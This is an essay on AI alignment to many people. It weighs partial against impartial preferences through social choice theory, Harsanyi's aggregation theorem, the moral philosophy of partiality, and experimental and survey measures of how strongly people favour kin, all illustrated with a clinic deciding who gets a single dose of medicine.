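# Should an AI aligned to humanity weigh people's partial or impartial preferences?

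## What a system that serves many people has to add up

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want them to. Its early theory mostly dealt with one person and one machine. Real systems usually affect many people, who want different things, and some of each person's preferences are about other people. A mother wants medicine for her own son more than for a stranger's son, but she may also sincerely believe that no child's life matters more than another's. The designers of a system that takes its directions from a whole population have to decide how it should treat both attitudes.

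A *principal* is a person whose preferences an AI system is meant to serve. A *partial* preference gives more weight to oneself, one's relatives or one's group than to strangers with equal stakes. An *impartial* preference gives equal stakes equal weight, no matter whose they are. The question is how much weight a system aligned to humanity should give to each kind of preference.

The original assistance game has one human, who knows what she wants, and one robot, which does not. Both do well only if she gets what she wants, so the robot's best plan is to learn from her behaviour. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) extended the game to several humans. If their preferences differ, no robot can match them all. The game also stops being fully cooperative, because the robot pursues a combined score while each human pursues her own, which gives her a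 reason to mislead the robot about what she likes. In a second paper under the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) showed that people's behaviour clearly shows their preferences if they earn a large enough share of the rewards by their own work.

Companies met the same problem in practice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to adjust a language model after its initial training, people compare pairs of answers, engineers fit a scoring function to the comparisons, and the model then learns to score well. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that the method's inventors designed it for a single person, but developers almost always apply it to comparisons from many people.

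Combining the preferences of people who disagree requires an *aggregation rule*, a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one ranking or choice. Engineers who fit a single score to conflicting comparisons are using something close to Borda count, an old voting rule, whether or not they intend to. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that with unlimited data and an unrestricted scoring function, the usual fitting step ranks answers exactly by Borda count. An answer's score under this rule is the chance that a randomly drawn person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. Borda count tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate.

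### Four kinds of preference

A man with a bad knee has a personal preference for an operation. His sister shows partial care when she wants him to have it ahead of the other people on the waiting list because he is her brother. A retired teacher in the same town shows impartial care by sending money every month to a malaria charity, with no view about which children get the bed nets so long as they need them. The man's former business partner, still angry about a debt, feels malice towards him and would be pleased to see him limp for another year, but would gain nothing else from it.

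The main distinction here is between personal and external preferences, which the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew in 1977. As BLTC Research's *Preference* summarizes it, a personal preference is about what I do or get, and an external preference is about what other people do or get. The sister, the teacher and the business partner all have external preferences, though few people would want a machine to treat the three alike. Some designers would exclude malicious preferences before adding up the rest, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed in slides hosted by the Future of Life Institute (2019).

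The line is hard to draw exactly. If the man cannot walk, his sister may have to drive him to work, and that part of her stake is personal. One could even argue that she only wants to be spared the worry, which would make her whole stake personal. The economist John Harsanyi thought this a mistake. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he argued that parents who make sacrifices for their children presumably do so mainly for the children's happiness, and that any pleasure the parents get from it is secondary. That seems true of most parents, and it means that an honest record of what people want will include their concern for other people.

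### Utility and the missing common scale

Economists keep such records as numbers. A person's *utility* for an outcome is a number that is higher the more she prefers it. The number need not measure pleasure or anything else in her head.

A person's choices between gambles can show how much more she prefers one thing to another, which a ranking alone can't. Suppose she ranks a week by the sea above a week in the mountains, and the mountains above a week at home. She is also indifferent between the mountains for certain and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the sea and a 30 per cent chance of home. If we set the utility of home at 0 and the sea at 10, the mountains must be at 7. This method, from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, works for anyone whose choices obey *expected utility theory*. Roughly, this means that she values a gamble at the average of its outcomes' utilities, each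 weighted by its probability.

The 0 and the 10 were arbitrary. Scoring home at 100, the mountains at 170 and the sea at 200 would represent her preferences equally well. In general, if U represents her preferences, so does aU + b, for any positive a and any b.

That freedom does no harm until somebody adds two people's numbers together. Suppose her husband would rather stay home, with 10 for home and 0 for the sea. If they must choose between those two, the totals are equal. Multiplying his numbers by five changes none of his own choices, but it makes home win easily. No choice that either of them makes alone could reveal which version of his numbers is right to add.

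People compare how much others would gain anyway. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Harsanyi (2008) gives the example of someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert who wonders which friend would enjoy it most. Answering this only requires comparing how much each friend would gain. Summing utilities likewise requires a common unit for measuring gains, but not a common zero. Lionel Robbins was an influential sceptic of such comparisons in the 1930s, and Ng argues in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that many modern economists still wrongly reject them. Harsanyi accepted that we will sometimes get these comparisons badly wrong, especially across cultures, but held that a mistaken judgement can still be meaningful.

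AI researchers often fix the unit by assumption. In one of their models, Fickinger and colleagues assume that each person's utilities over all the available options add up to 1. That assumption sets how much influence each person gets, and someone with a lot at stake might reasonably object to it.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Most of the argument about combining preferences starts from a result in Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Applied to an AI system, it has three conditions:

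1. Every person's preferences obey expected utility theory.
2. The system's preferences obey it too.
3. If every person prefers one option to another, so does the system. The options can be gambles.

Then the system's utility for any outcome x must be a weighted sum of the people's utilities:

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The weights do not depend on the outcome. The third condition allows some people to have a weight of zero. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves uses a stronger condition, which also requires the system to prefer an option that is better for somebody and worse for nobody. Everyone's weight is then above zero.

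Surprisingly weak assumptions force the system to add up people's utilities. An example with made-up numbers shows how other rules can fail. Suppose a prize can go to Eve (10 for her, 0 for Finn), go to Finn (0 for her, 10 for him), or be shared (4 each). The system scores each outcome by the utility of whoever does worse, so sharing scores 4 and giving the whole prize to either person scores 0. Now add the option of a fair coin toss for the whole prize. Eve and Finn each expect 5 from the toss, so both prefer it to sharing. But the system averages its own scores for the two results, which values the toss at 0, so it makes them share even though the only two people it serves both prefer the toss.

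*Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses this argument against building a preference for equality into an AI. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they were wiser.) But a believer in equality can reply that one of the two people will have nothing after the toss, and that their agreeing to it beforehand does not make that outcome acceptable. Greaves counts this objection among the principled reasons for rejecting the unanimity condition.

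A commenter under the same post raised a different problem. One agent wants 90 per cent of the universe made into paperclips, another wants 90 per cent made into staples, and if they fight, each has a 30 per cent chance of winning. An AI that must leave neither worse off than the fight would cannot choose paperclips or staples for certain. It has to prefer a coin toss between them to either one. Expected utility theory rules that out, because the value of the toss is an average of the values of the two outcomes, and an average cannot be higher than both. So anyone who sees the system as a bargain that people must be willing to join has a reason to doubt the second condition.

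The theorem also requires people to agree about probabilities. When they disagree, people whose predictions turn out to be correct get more weight, according to a result by Andrew Critch, Russell and Nishant Desai described in Russell's slides.

Amartya Sen's more basic objection was that numbers derived from people's choices between gambles need not measure how well their lives go. A cautious person and a bold one might benefit equally from a sum of money and still bet differently over it. Greaves replies that the ordinary notion of well-being has no exact scale, so Harsanyi was entitled to supply one. The objection looks still weaker against a system meant to serve preferences, because choices between gambles reveal preferences.

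If the system should add up people's utilities, two questions remain, and the first is how much weight each person gets. Each person's unit of utility is arbitrary, and doubling her utilities while halving her weight leaves the sum unchanged, so "equal weights" has no meaning without a common scale. Weymark (2013), in *Harsanyi, John C. (1920–2000)*, describes Harsanyi's separate argument for counting everyone equally, in which a judge imagines having an equal chance of being anyone in society.

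The other open question is which preferences go into the sum. U₁ could represent everything the first person prefers, including what she wants for her children and her enemies, or only her preferences about her own welfare. The mathematics works either way. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the theorem most naturally fits preferences about one's own welfare, and they warn that people who collect preferences often do not know which kind they have collected. For example, most users may say they would enjoy a chatbot that can write copyrighted stories, but their answers may change if they are asked what would be best all things considered, including the law and the effect on authors.

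Harsanyi kept external preferences out of the social sum, but leaving them out can violate the unanimity condition. Suppose a dose of medicine would be worth 6 to a father and 5 to his daughter, and he cares about her gains twice as much as his own. Both want her to have it, but a system that adds up only the personal parts of their preferences gives it to him.

Adding up whole preferences also creates a problem that Dworkin called double counting. A person whom many others love has their preferences behind her claim as well as her own, while a person without family or friends has only her own.

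### The treatment example

To compare the proposals, suppose a clinic has a single dose of a medicine, which it cannot split, and an AI system decides who gets it. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) tests ways of combining conflicting preferences on a similar problem, kidney allocation, among other things.

Ben would gain 10 from the dose and Carl would gain 12. Ana is Ben's mother. Her *care weight* for him is 0.5, which means that each unit he gains is worth half a unit to her. Dan resents Ben and has a care weight of −0.4 for him. Carl is new in town and has no family, and nobody else cares about him.

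| | If Ben gets the dose | If Carl gets the dose |
|---|---|---|
| Ben | 10 | 0 |
| Carl | 0 | 12 |
| Ana | 5 | 0 |
| Dan | −4 | 0 |

The example assumes that all the numbers are on one common scale, which nobody knows how to get from choices alone. It also assumes that Ana and Dan have no personal stake, so Ana will not lose wages nursing Ben and Dan will not inherit Ben's house, and that Ben and Carl care only about themselves. Finally, it assumes that the system knows all this and that nobody lies to it.

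### Who counts

The table has four rows because somebody decided whose preferences the clinic should count. If its principals are everyone in town, Ana and Dan are included, and someone has to decide whether a mother's love or an enemy's resentment deserves any weight. That question doesn't arise if the principals are only the clinic's patients, because Ana and Dan are then left out.

Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, calls the question of whose values count *standing*, and argues that designers cannot leave it to society. Society's values depend on who its members are, so using those values to decide membership would be circular. The choice also creates incentives. In Baum's grimmest case, a system follows the combined values of everyone now alive, so a group can get its way by killing the people who disagree.

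In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) define stakeholders as everyone a system affects, which can include the public at large. They accept that some groups' preferences may deserve more weight than others' at a given stage, and they want those weights decided democratically too, for instance by a council that deliberates with expert advice. This is more attractive than leaving the decision to a few engineers, who make most such choices now. But Baum's point still applies, because someone has to choose who sits on the council.

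## Whether favouring one's own is a bias or a legitimate claim

Ana wants the only dose for her son. Her preference may be a bias that a fair system should correct, or a claim that it should respect. Philosophers have argued about favouring one's family for more than two centuries, but nearly always about what a person should do, so suppose first that Ana herself has the dose and must choose between Ben and Carl.

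### The case for ignoring whose child it is

The English political philosopher William Godwin made this case in its harshest form in *Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793). He imagined a palace fire in which a rescuer can save either the archbishop François Fénelon or his valet, but not both. Fénelon is about to write a book that will make thousands of readers better and happier. Godwin thought that the rescuer should save Fénelon, and that the valet himself ought to agree. He gave the same answer for a case where the valet is the rescuer's father or brother. In the text reproduced in The Ethics of Suicide's *William Godwin*, he asked "What magic is there in the pronoun 'my'" that could overturn an impartial judgement. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin*, the servant is a chambermaid who turns out to be the rescuer's mother.

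Godwin had two reasons for saving Fénelon. The first was that thousands of readers had a stake in his survival, which any impartial count would include. The second was that Fénelon was a man of more worth than his valet, capable of a more refined happiness. Few people who call themselves impartial today would accept the second reason. An AI that followed it would have to find out whether Ben or Carl was the better man. Giving equal weight to equal stakes only requires it to compare how much each would gain. Carl would gain 12 and Ben 10, so the AI would favour Carl regardless of who Ben's mother is.

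Godwin argued about gratitude that if two people each put their own benefactor first, they cannot both be right, because neither benefactor can be both better and worse than the other. But this assumes that favouring someone means judging him to be better. Ana may favour Ben over Carl just because Ben is her son, without thinking him a better man or more useful to the town. Another mother would have the same kind of reason to favour her own son. Philosophers call such reasons agent-relative, because they give different people different aims. Godwin assumed that no such reasons exist, which is the point in dispute.

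In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), the philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote that, from the point of view of the universe, one person's good matters no more than anyone else's. He found this impartial principle self-evident, but he could not show that someone who cared only about her own happiness was irrational, and he left the conflict between impartiality and self-interest unresolved.

Peter Singer, in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), started from a case that almost nobody disputes. If you pass a child drowning in a shallow pond, you ought to wade in and help, even if it ruins your clothes. He explained this by the principle that we ought to prevent something very bad if we can do so without giving up anything of comparable moral importance. The principle applies at any distance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams* calls this a classic move from a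 particular obligation to a general one, in this case from saving the child in the pond to rescuing, if one can, every dying child anywhere.

Many people accept a duty to save the child in the pond but reject Singer's general principle. Even if they are wrong, the principle would not require Ana to help Carl, because she would have to give up Ben's treatment, which is surely of comparable importance. The principle counts most strongly against parents who pay for a child's third holiday of the year while strangers' children die, and much less against someone choosing between two sick men.

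### One thought too many

Bernard Williams thought impartial philosophers were wrong to require an impartial justification for favouring one's own. In *Persons, Character and Morality* (1976) he discussed a man who can save only one of two people in equal danger, one of whom is his wife. Defenders of impartial morality usually allow him to save her, on the grounds that a good general rule would let husbands do so. Williams replied that a man who needed this justification would have "one thought too many", since his wife might hope that he acted simply because it was her. Williams also thought that such attachments give people their reasons for going on living, so it is unreasonable to demand that people give them up whenever doing so would produce more good overall.

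This argument is convincing about motives, since most of us would think less of a husband who stopped to consult a theory. It is less convincing about what he may do when the stakes are unequal. If he had to choose between his wife's finger and a stranger's life, we would hope he thought before favouring his wife.

In *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, Samuel Scheffler (1982) tried to specify how much more weight people may give their own interests than other people's. He was arguing against consequentialism, the view that everyone must always do whatever has the best overall outcome, judged impartially. He first considered letting people do as they liked half of the time, as long as they produced the best outcomes in the other half. He rejected this because it would split each person into a perfect egoist and a perfect consequentialist, and the egoist would be under no moral limits. He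 preferred to let each person give their own interests M times as much weight as anyone else's in every decision.

Suppose an agent wants to do P, although an alternative, A, would be better overall. She may still do P if

(loss to others from P rather than A) ≤ M × (loss to her from A rather than P)

for every such alternative. With M at 1 she must always do what is best overall, and her freedom grows as M grows.

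Carl loses 12 if Ana gives the dose to Ben, and Ben loses 10 if she gives it to Carl. We can treat Ben's loss as a loss to Ana's own concerns, so she may choose Ben if 10M is at least 12, which means M must be at least 1.2. She therefore needs permission to count her son's good a fifth more heavily than a stranger's, which seems a very modest request.

The calculation stretches Scheffler's definition, which concerns the agent's own interests, though he did say that the permission would cover time and energy spent on personal relationships. Bennett (1989), in *Two Departures from Consequentialism*, also reads him broadly, taking the permission to cover whatever the agent naturally wants, including another person's well-being. On a narrower reading, Ana's own loss is only the 5 units that come from her care for Ben, and Ben counts with Carl among the "others", whose net loss is 12 − 10 = 2.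 Since 2 is less than 5, the strange result is that she needs no extra weight. But this again double counts in Ben's favour.

Scheffler admitted that the mathematical precision was artificial. He did not say how large M should be, or whether some sacrifices are so great that morality can never require them. The fixed ratio is also open to doubt, because it is the same for tiny stakes and enormous ones. Mulgan (1997) sketches a permission without a fixed ratio in *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory*.

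Shelly Kagan, in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?* (1984), found a more serious problem. The formula includes how much others lose, but not whether the agent causes the loss or merely allows it. Most people think they need not pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life. Any M large enough to permit keeping the money, Kagan argued, would also permit someone to kill a rich uncle to inherit $10,000. The same problem arises at the clinic if Carl already has the dose and Ana could steal it. Carl would still lose 12 and Ben would still gain 10, so an M of 1.2 would permit the theft.

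Scheffler answered that the agent's losses are not really the same in the two cases. A murderer gets the money together with horror, shame and the risk of prison, so he loses much less by giving it up than he would by giving up $10,000 of his own. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that guilt and the risk of arrest would be a loss of 3 for Ana. She then loses only 7 by leaving the dose with Carl, and the theft is permitted only if 7M is at least 12. With an M of 1.5, she may give Ben a dose that was hers to give, but she may not steal one for him.

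Scheffler recognised that this works only for people with ordinary feelings in ordinary circumstances, and he went on to explore an outright ban on harming others for one's own ends. A machine that stole for Ana would feel no guilt, and she might never find out. So a designer who wanted to build M into an AI would also need to build in the ban.

### Permission or duty

Scheffler's rule never forbids the best overall outcome, so Ana may also give the dose to Carl. Many parents would reject this because they think they owe their children something, and that a mother who gave away her son's medicine for a gain of two units would have wronged him.

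Scheffler later took this thought further in *Relationships and Responsibilities* (1997), arguing that valuing a relationship for its own sake partly consists in seeing it as a source of special duties. *Love as Valuing a Relationship* (Niko Kolodny, 2003) similarly argues that a mother has reason to love her son because he is her son, not because of his good qualities. This explains rather well why parents do not want to exchange their children for more talented ones. If this account is right, Ana's preference for Ben is no more a bias than keeping a promise to him would be.

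Scheffler also saw that people outside a close relationship might object to special duties. Those in the relationship already enjoy its benefits, and special duties give them a further advantage over everyone else. Carl has no mother to owe him anything, so if everyone in town looks after their own first, he comes last with all of them. I would not say this refutes special duties, but it explains why a town needs a clinic as well as families.

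### Defences that start from everyone's good

Some philosophers accept Sidgwick's point of view of the universe and still want parents to favour their children, arguing that partial habits do the most good overall. Sidgwick thought that universal happiness would suffer if people cared as much about others' happiness as their own. People are usually best placed to know and meet their own needs, and much the same is true of a mother and her small child's needs. Robert Goodin, in *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy* (1995), likewise holds that in private life people do better to follow rules and develop good character traits than to calculate the best outcome each time.

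Harsanyi gave this kind of argument a more exact form in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, reprinted in Sen and Williams (1982), *Utilitarianism and beyond*. He argued that we should compare whole rules, assuming everyone knows which rule is in force, and count how each would affect people's expectations and incentives. His example was keeping promises. Applied to families, the argument would be roughly that if everyone knew parents would give their children's medicine to any stranger who would benefit slightly more, children could not rely on their parents, and parents would have less reason to buy medicine.

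Even Godwin allowed that a man should ordinarily provide for his wife and children before strangers, as long as society provides for people so irregularly and capriciously. That way, each needy person at least has someone to turn to. According to Thomas's *William Godwin*, Godwin was unhappy with the argument of his book and soon began to revise it. He later counted its unqualified condemnation of private affections among its errors.

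The weakness of all these defences is that they depend on the facts, so they would no longer permit people to favour their own if an impartial arrangement worked better. Anyone who agrees with Williams will add that a mother's love should not need statistics about the town to justify it.

Harsanyi's other proposal depends less on such facts. He agreed with John Rawls that traditional utilitarianism is too strict, because someone who feels like reading a novel must first ask whether she could do more good by helping the poor. People value being free from such demands, so Harsanyi's essay adds a value V for free choice. If the best available outcome has social utility W1 and another has the lower utility W2, a person may choose the second as long as

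W2 + V ≥ W1

Harsanyi was thinking about how people spend their days and did not discuss medicine, but we can try his rule on Ana. If we count only what Ben and Carl would gain, W1 is 12 and W2 is 10, so she may choose Ben if her freedom to choose is worth at least 2.

Harsanyi's rule differs from Scheffler's when the stakes grow. If Ben would gain 100 and Carl 120, an M of 1.2 is still enough, but V now has to be 20. If V stays the same size, Harsanyi's rule allows small departures from the best outcome but not large ones. That seems right for novels, but whether it seems right for sons depends on whether one sees a parent's choice as a kind of freedom or as a response to what she owes her child.

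### What evolution can settle

Much of the case for partiality rests on how obvious it seems. Kagan complained that almost everyone uncritically accepts the objection that consequentialism demands too much. Evolution could explain why partiality would seem obviously justified even if it weren't.

A gene that makes an animal help its relatives can spread, because the relatives are likely to carry the same gene. Under the rule that the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964, such helping spreads when the benefit to the relative, multiplied by the degree of relatedness, exceeds the loss to the helper. For a parent and child, relatedness is one half. Parents who loved their children therefore left more descendants than parents who did not, and would have done so whether or not strangers' children mattered just as much.

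In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) explain the argument with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. You might still be right, but you no longer have any good reason to think so. According to Dale and Saad, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer argued in 2012 that the evolutionary origin of our values undermines the justification for egoistic values in this way, but not for universal benevolence. If the argument also covers love of kin, which helps one's genes in much the same way, a designer might have grounds to discount Ana's preference for Ben.

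It is hard to limit this argument to partiality, though. Joyce thinks that people's whole moral sense evolved because it helped them cooperate. If that origin discredits all of it, Ana loses her reason to favour Ben, but the designer also loses the reason to favour Carl. Dale and Saad also see a practical danger in training a system to drop prejudice in favour of the human species because that prejudice comes from tribal instincts. The system might then drop other beliefs with the same origin, perhaps including warranted ones about the importance of friends and family.

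A simpler objection applies when the system's job is to serve preferences. The pill produced a belief, which can be false, but Ana's wish for Ben to get better is not a belief. She could read all of Hamilton and want it just as much. If designers aim at what people would want with full information, the evolutionary explanation matters only to the extent that learning it would change people's preferences, and few parents love their children less after studying biology. So the argument may weaken Ana's claim to be morally right, but it gives little reason to discount her preference.

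Other people use evolution to defend partiality. They make the vague phrase "human values" more precise by defining it as whatever our species evolved to care about, which psychologists can study. By that definition, love of kin is a human value, and an AI that ignored it would be misaligned. But we also evolved a sense of fairness, which helps unrelated people live together, and a suspicion of outsiders that few of us would want a powerful machine to share. Our evolved values can therefore be read as supporting either equal concern for everyone or loyalty to one's own group.

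The evolutionary origin of a desire does not show that anyone should satisfy it. Evolution also gave people a strong taste for sugar and fat, and many are grateful for help in resisting it. A designer can use the biology to predict that love of kin will be strong and nearly universal, but this does not establish how much it should count.

### Whether the permission passes to the clinic's system

In the clinic case, the AI system decides who gets the dose, and it has no son. Even if Ana may choose Ben, it does not follow that the system may.

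Scheffler's permission exists because morality can be too demanding for the person who has to act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives*, only the effects on the person who has the duty are relevant to how demanding it is. The system loses nothing by giving the dose to Carl, so its own loss in the formula is 0. The others lose 2 if Ben gets the dose, which is more than M × 0 however large M is. Ana will suffer if Carl gets the dose, but she isn't the one being asked to give it to him.

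The other defences of favouring one's own are also hard to apply to an AI system. Ana has duties to Ben because of their relationship, but the system has no such relationship with him. Free choice has value for the person who chooses, so Ana doesn't get that value when a machine chooses for her. Godwin let people provide for their own families first because nobody was providing for everyone in an orderly way, but a system that can compare all the patients in town might do so.

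Goodin makes the general case against partial officials. Critics call utilitarianism cold, calculating and blind to personal ties. He more or less agrees that these are faults in a guide to private life, but he thinks they are virtues in a public official. Officials have personal attachments like everyone else, but they should set them aside as far as they can, because they serve the public at large and "must not play favorites". They should also calculate. A health official who does not stop to think is negligent, even if a husband who does may have one thought too many. The clinic's system looks much more like the official than like the husband.

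The obvious reply is that the system would be following Ana's attachments, not its own. A taxi driver who takes her to the hospital to see Ben is not biased in favour of Ben, and can do the job properly without having children. Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy supports this reply. It holds that the final test of what is good for someone can only be that person's own wants and preferences. Ana wants her son to live more than she wants almost anything for herself, so a system that served all her preferences except this one would misrepresent what she wants.

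I think the reply is correct about the taxi but fails at the clinic. The taxi has one passenger, while the clinic's system has four principals. If the system owes Ana help with what she cares about, it owes Carl the same, and he cares about getting the dose. Scheffler's rule lets Ana favour Ben when the choice is hers, but it gives her no right to other people's help, and it would let Carl favour himself if the choice were his. The system has only one dose, so it cannot act on both permissions. Godwin was wrong to say that two people cannot both be right to prefer their own benefactors. But one agent acting for both people cannot put both benefactors first, so his complaint about "my" has some force here.

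Ana's attachment still matters in two ways. First, it affects which decisions the system should take at all. If Ana had bought the dose herself, the arguments for letting her favour her own would apply in full, and a system that seized it for Carl would override a choice that was hers to make. Similarly, Dale and Saad hold that a personal assistant that can significantly affect only its user may simply follow her preferences, but that a system able to shape humanity's whole future should not depend on one person's whims. A clinic's system is somewhere between the two, but the clinic's medicine belongs to the public.

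Second, the system could count Ana's concern as one preference among many, without adopting it as its own. Goodin would probably object even to this. He wants officials to promote people's basic interests, meaning the resources and capabilities that are useful whatever their aims, and he thinks this is more practical than tracking everyone's particular preferences. Both patients have a basic interest in the medicine, but Ana does not, because she is not ill.

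People who care about partiality may be dissatisfied for the opposite reason. Sen and Williams complain that utilitarians treat a person as a place where utility is located, much as an analyst of national petrol consumption treats a petrol tank. Ana's love for Ben would enter the sum as 5 units, which 5 units of anything else could cancel. Williams thought a wife could hope for much more than that from her husband. It may be as much as a mother can ask of a public clinic, but the system would still have to know how strongly she cares, and the 0.5 in the example was made up.

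## Measuring how far people favour their own

To count Ana's concern for Ben, the clinic's system needs an estimate in place of the made-up 0.5. Researchers get such estimates by asking people to divide money, then working out which care weights would explain the division. Asking Ana for the number would not help much, because few people know what it would mean to care about someone half as much as about themselves.

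Some experiments make people choose between money for themselves and money for someone else, which gives a care weight like the one in the treatment example. Others make people divide money between a relative and a stranger. This shows how much more they care about the relative than about the stranger, but not how much they care about either.

### Giving up money for someone else

In *Social Discounting* (2006), Jones and Rachlin had people imagine a list of the hundred people closest to them, from the dearest down to a mere acquaintance. Participants then chose between a sum for themselves and $75 for the person at some place on the list. By varying the sum, the researchers could find the most that someone would give up so that this person got the $75. The amount fell along a hyperbola:

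v = V / (1 + kN)

Here N is the person's place on the list and v is the money given up. V is what v would be at a distance of zero, and k sets how fast generosity falls with distance. Psychologists call this decline *social discounting*, because a curve of the same shape describes how people value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it.

If V is 75 and k is 0.05, which are made-up values, someone would give up about $71 for the first person on the list, $37.50 for the twentieth and $12.50 for the hundredth. The amount falls fastest at the start, by $34 over the first nineteen steps and by only $25 over the next eighty. If a dollar is worth the same to everyone, dividing by 75 turns these amounts into care weights of 0.95, 0.5 and 0.17. On this curve, Ana's 0.5 is the weight people give the twentieth person on their list, which seems low for a son.

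A dollar isn't worth the same to everyone. If Ben is poor, Ana may give up more for him because he needs the money, and the formula would wrongly count this as love. If they share a household, she may also get some of the money back, and that part of her generosity is a personal preference.

*Real and hypothetical rewards in self-control and social discounting* (Locey, Jones and Rachlin, 2011) compared real with imaginary money and found no significant difference in how steeply generosity fell with social distance. This eases the concern that people are more generous when the money is imaginary, although a laboratory can only afford to test small sums, and a difference that is not significant may still exist. There is also some evidence that the task reflects how people behave outside the laboratory. In *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations*, six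 groups who had shown extraordinary altruism in real life valued the welfare of distant others more than ordinary people did in the same kind of task.

People tend to be more generous to relatives than closeness alone would predict, which the curve misses because it places relatives and friends on a single scale. The size of this *kinship premium* varies between cultures. In *Cross-cultural study of kinship premium and social discounting of generosity*, Liu, Derrington and colleagues (2023) had 51 Chinese and 51 French students divide sums of money between themselves and people they named from their own lives. The researchers picked one of each student's 40 decisions at random and paid the student and the recipient a tenth of the amounts chosen. Chinese students gave more than French students to close relatives, but the two groups did not differ significantly in what they gave to friends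 and other non-relatives, however close.

Earlier comparisons of Asian and Western students had conflicting results, so these findings may not hold for the two countries as a whole. The design also has problems at both ends of the scale. Students sent the money to their relatives themselves, so some may have been generous because their relatives would find out. At the largest distances, the money went to a charity because students could not name a stranger. Many people would rather give to a charity than to a stranger who may not need the money.

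A more serious difficulty is that care weights depend on what is at stake. *Social discounting of pain* describes experiments in which people accepted pain to spare an anonymous stranger they would never meet again. Participants paid more to relieve another participant's pain than to relieve similar pain of their own. A stranger's care weight was therefore above 1 for pain, although it is usually far below 1 for money. Perhaps people just dislike being responsible for someone else's suffering, which is not the same as caring about it. Still, a dose of medicine is more like pain relief than like $75, so if the clinic took its weights from experiments with money, it might badly underestimate how much the townspeople would care about Carl.

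### Dividing money between relatives and strangers

*Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2025) reports the first large global survey of favouritism. It analyses answers from 63,788 people in 60 countries, whom the polling company Gallup interviewed in late 2020 and early 2021, mostly by telephone. Respondents imagined that they had earned $1,000, or a comparable sum for their country. They had to divide all of it between two other people with the same standard of living, so their own interests were not at stake. One was a random stranger from their own country. The other might be a relative, a friend, a neighbour, or someone who shared their religion or ethnic background. In the last question, they divided the money between a compatriot and someone from anywhere in the world.

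On average, the closer person got 63.4 per cent of what was being divided. People favoured relatives more than any other group in 55 of the 60 countries. But half of all decisions were equal splits, and in another 15 per cent the closer person got everything, so rather few people chose a division near the average.

The more distant person got about 26 per cent in China, India and Israel, and 46 per cent in Ethiopia. Yet a person's country explained only 8.4 per cent of the variation between individuals. Some of the rest must be noise, but it would clearly be a mistake to assume that Ana is as partial as the average person in her country.

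The 63.4 per cent can be turned into a ratio of care weights. Cappelen and colleagues suggest one way to do this, which is to assume that when someone has twice as much of the money, the next dollar is worth half as much to them. A respondent who cares about both people will then move money towards the closer one until a further dollar would do as much good, by her own weights, in either place. This happens when

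(weight on closer person) / (weight on stranger) = 63.4 / 36.6 ≈ 1.7

So the average respondent acts as if she cares roughly 1.7 times as much about the closer person. The ratio for relatives alone would be higher, because the 63.4 per cent figure also covers neighbours, fellow believers and compatriots.

We can compare this with the ratio of 1.2 that Ana needed under Scheffler's rule, above which she also prefers Ben to have the dose. In the survey, anyone who gave a relative more than about $545 of the $1,000 exceeded that ratio. In Ana's place, a person of average partiality would therefore side with Ben, while the respondents who split the money equally throughout, about a quarter of the total, would side with Carl.

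The ratio also changes an entry in the treatment example, which assumes that Ana does not care about Carl at all. If her care weight for Ben is 0.5 and she cares 1.7 times as much about him as about a stranger, her weight for Carl is about 0.29. His treatment would then be worth about 3.5 to her instead of 0. We can't get the 0.5 from the survey, because a woman who cares deeply about everyone may divide the $1,000 in exactly the same way as a woman who hardly cares about anyone.

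I don't put much trust in the 1.7 either, because it depends heavily on the assumption about money. If doubling someone's money reduced the value of their next dollar to a quarter of what it was, the same answers would imply a ratio of 3. If it reduced the value only to about 70 per cent, the ratio would be 1.3. The answers don't show which assumption is right. Both ratios are above 1.2, so the average respondent would choose Ben either way, but a system adding Ana's preferences to other people's would get quite different totals depending on the ratio.

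### What people do and what they approve of

People might favour their relatives and still think it wrong, the way many people eat meat but feel guilty about it. If so, an AI designer who wanted to respect their considered views would have a reason to discount the favouritism.

Cappelen and colleagues tested this by asking a random half of their respondents how they would divide the money if they did what they thought was morally right. The closer person's share fell by only 0.6 percentage points. People therefore seem prepared to defend most of the favouritism in the survey. The researchers also told some of these respondents to assume that both recipients were equally good people, which made no significant difference. This counts against Godwin's assumption that favouring someone means judging him to be better.

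The two questions may be too similar, though, to reveal whether people think their own partiality is wrong. Respondents could not keep any of the money, so even those whose question didn't mention morality may have treated it as a moral one. People may also answer differently when they judge as citizens and none of their relatives are involved.

How people judge others' partiality is a separate question. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) reviews psychological research in which people tended to find breaking a rule more acceptable when it helped a relative or group member than when it helped a stranger. Most people would probably excuse Ana for choosing her son Ben. But they could excuse her without expecting her to choose him, so this doesn't show whether they would blame her for giving Ben's dose to Carl.

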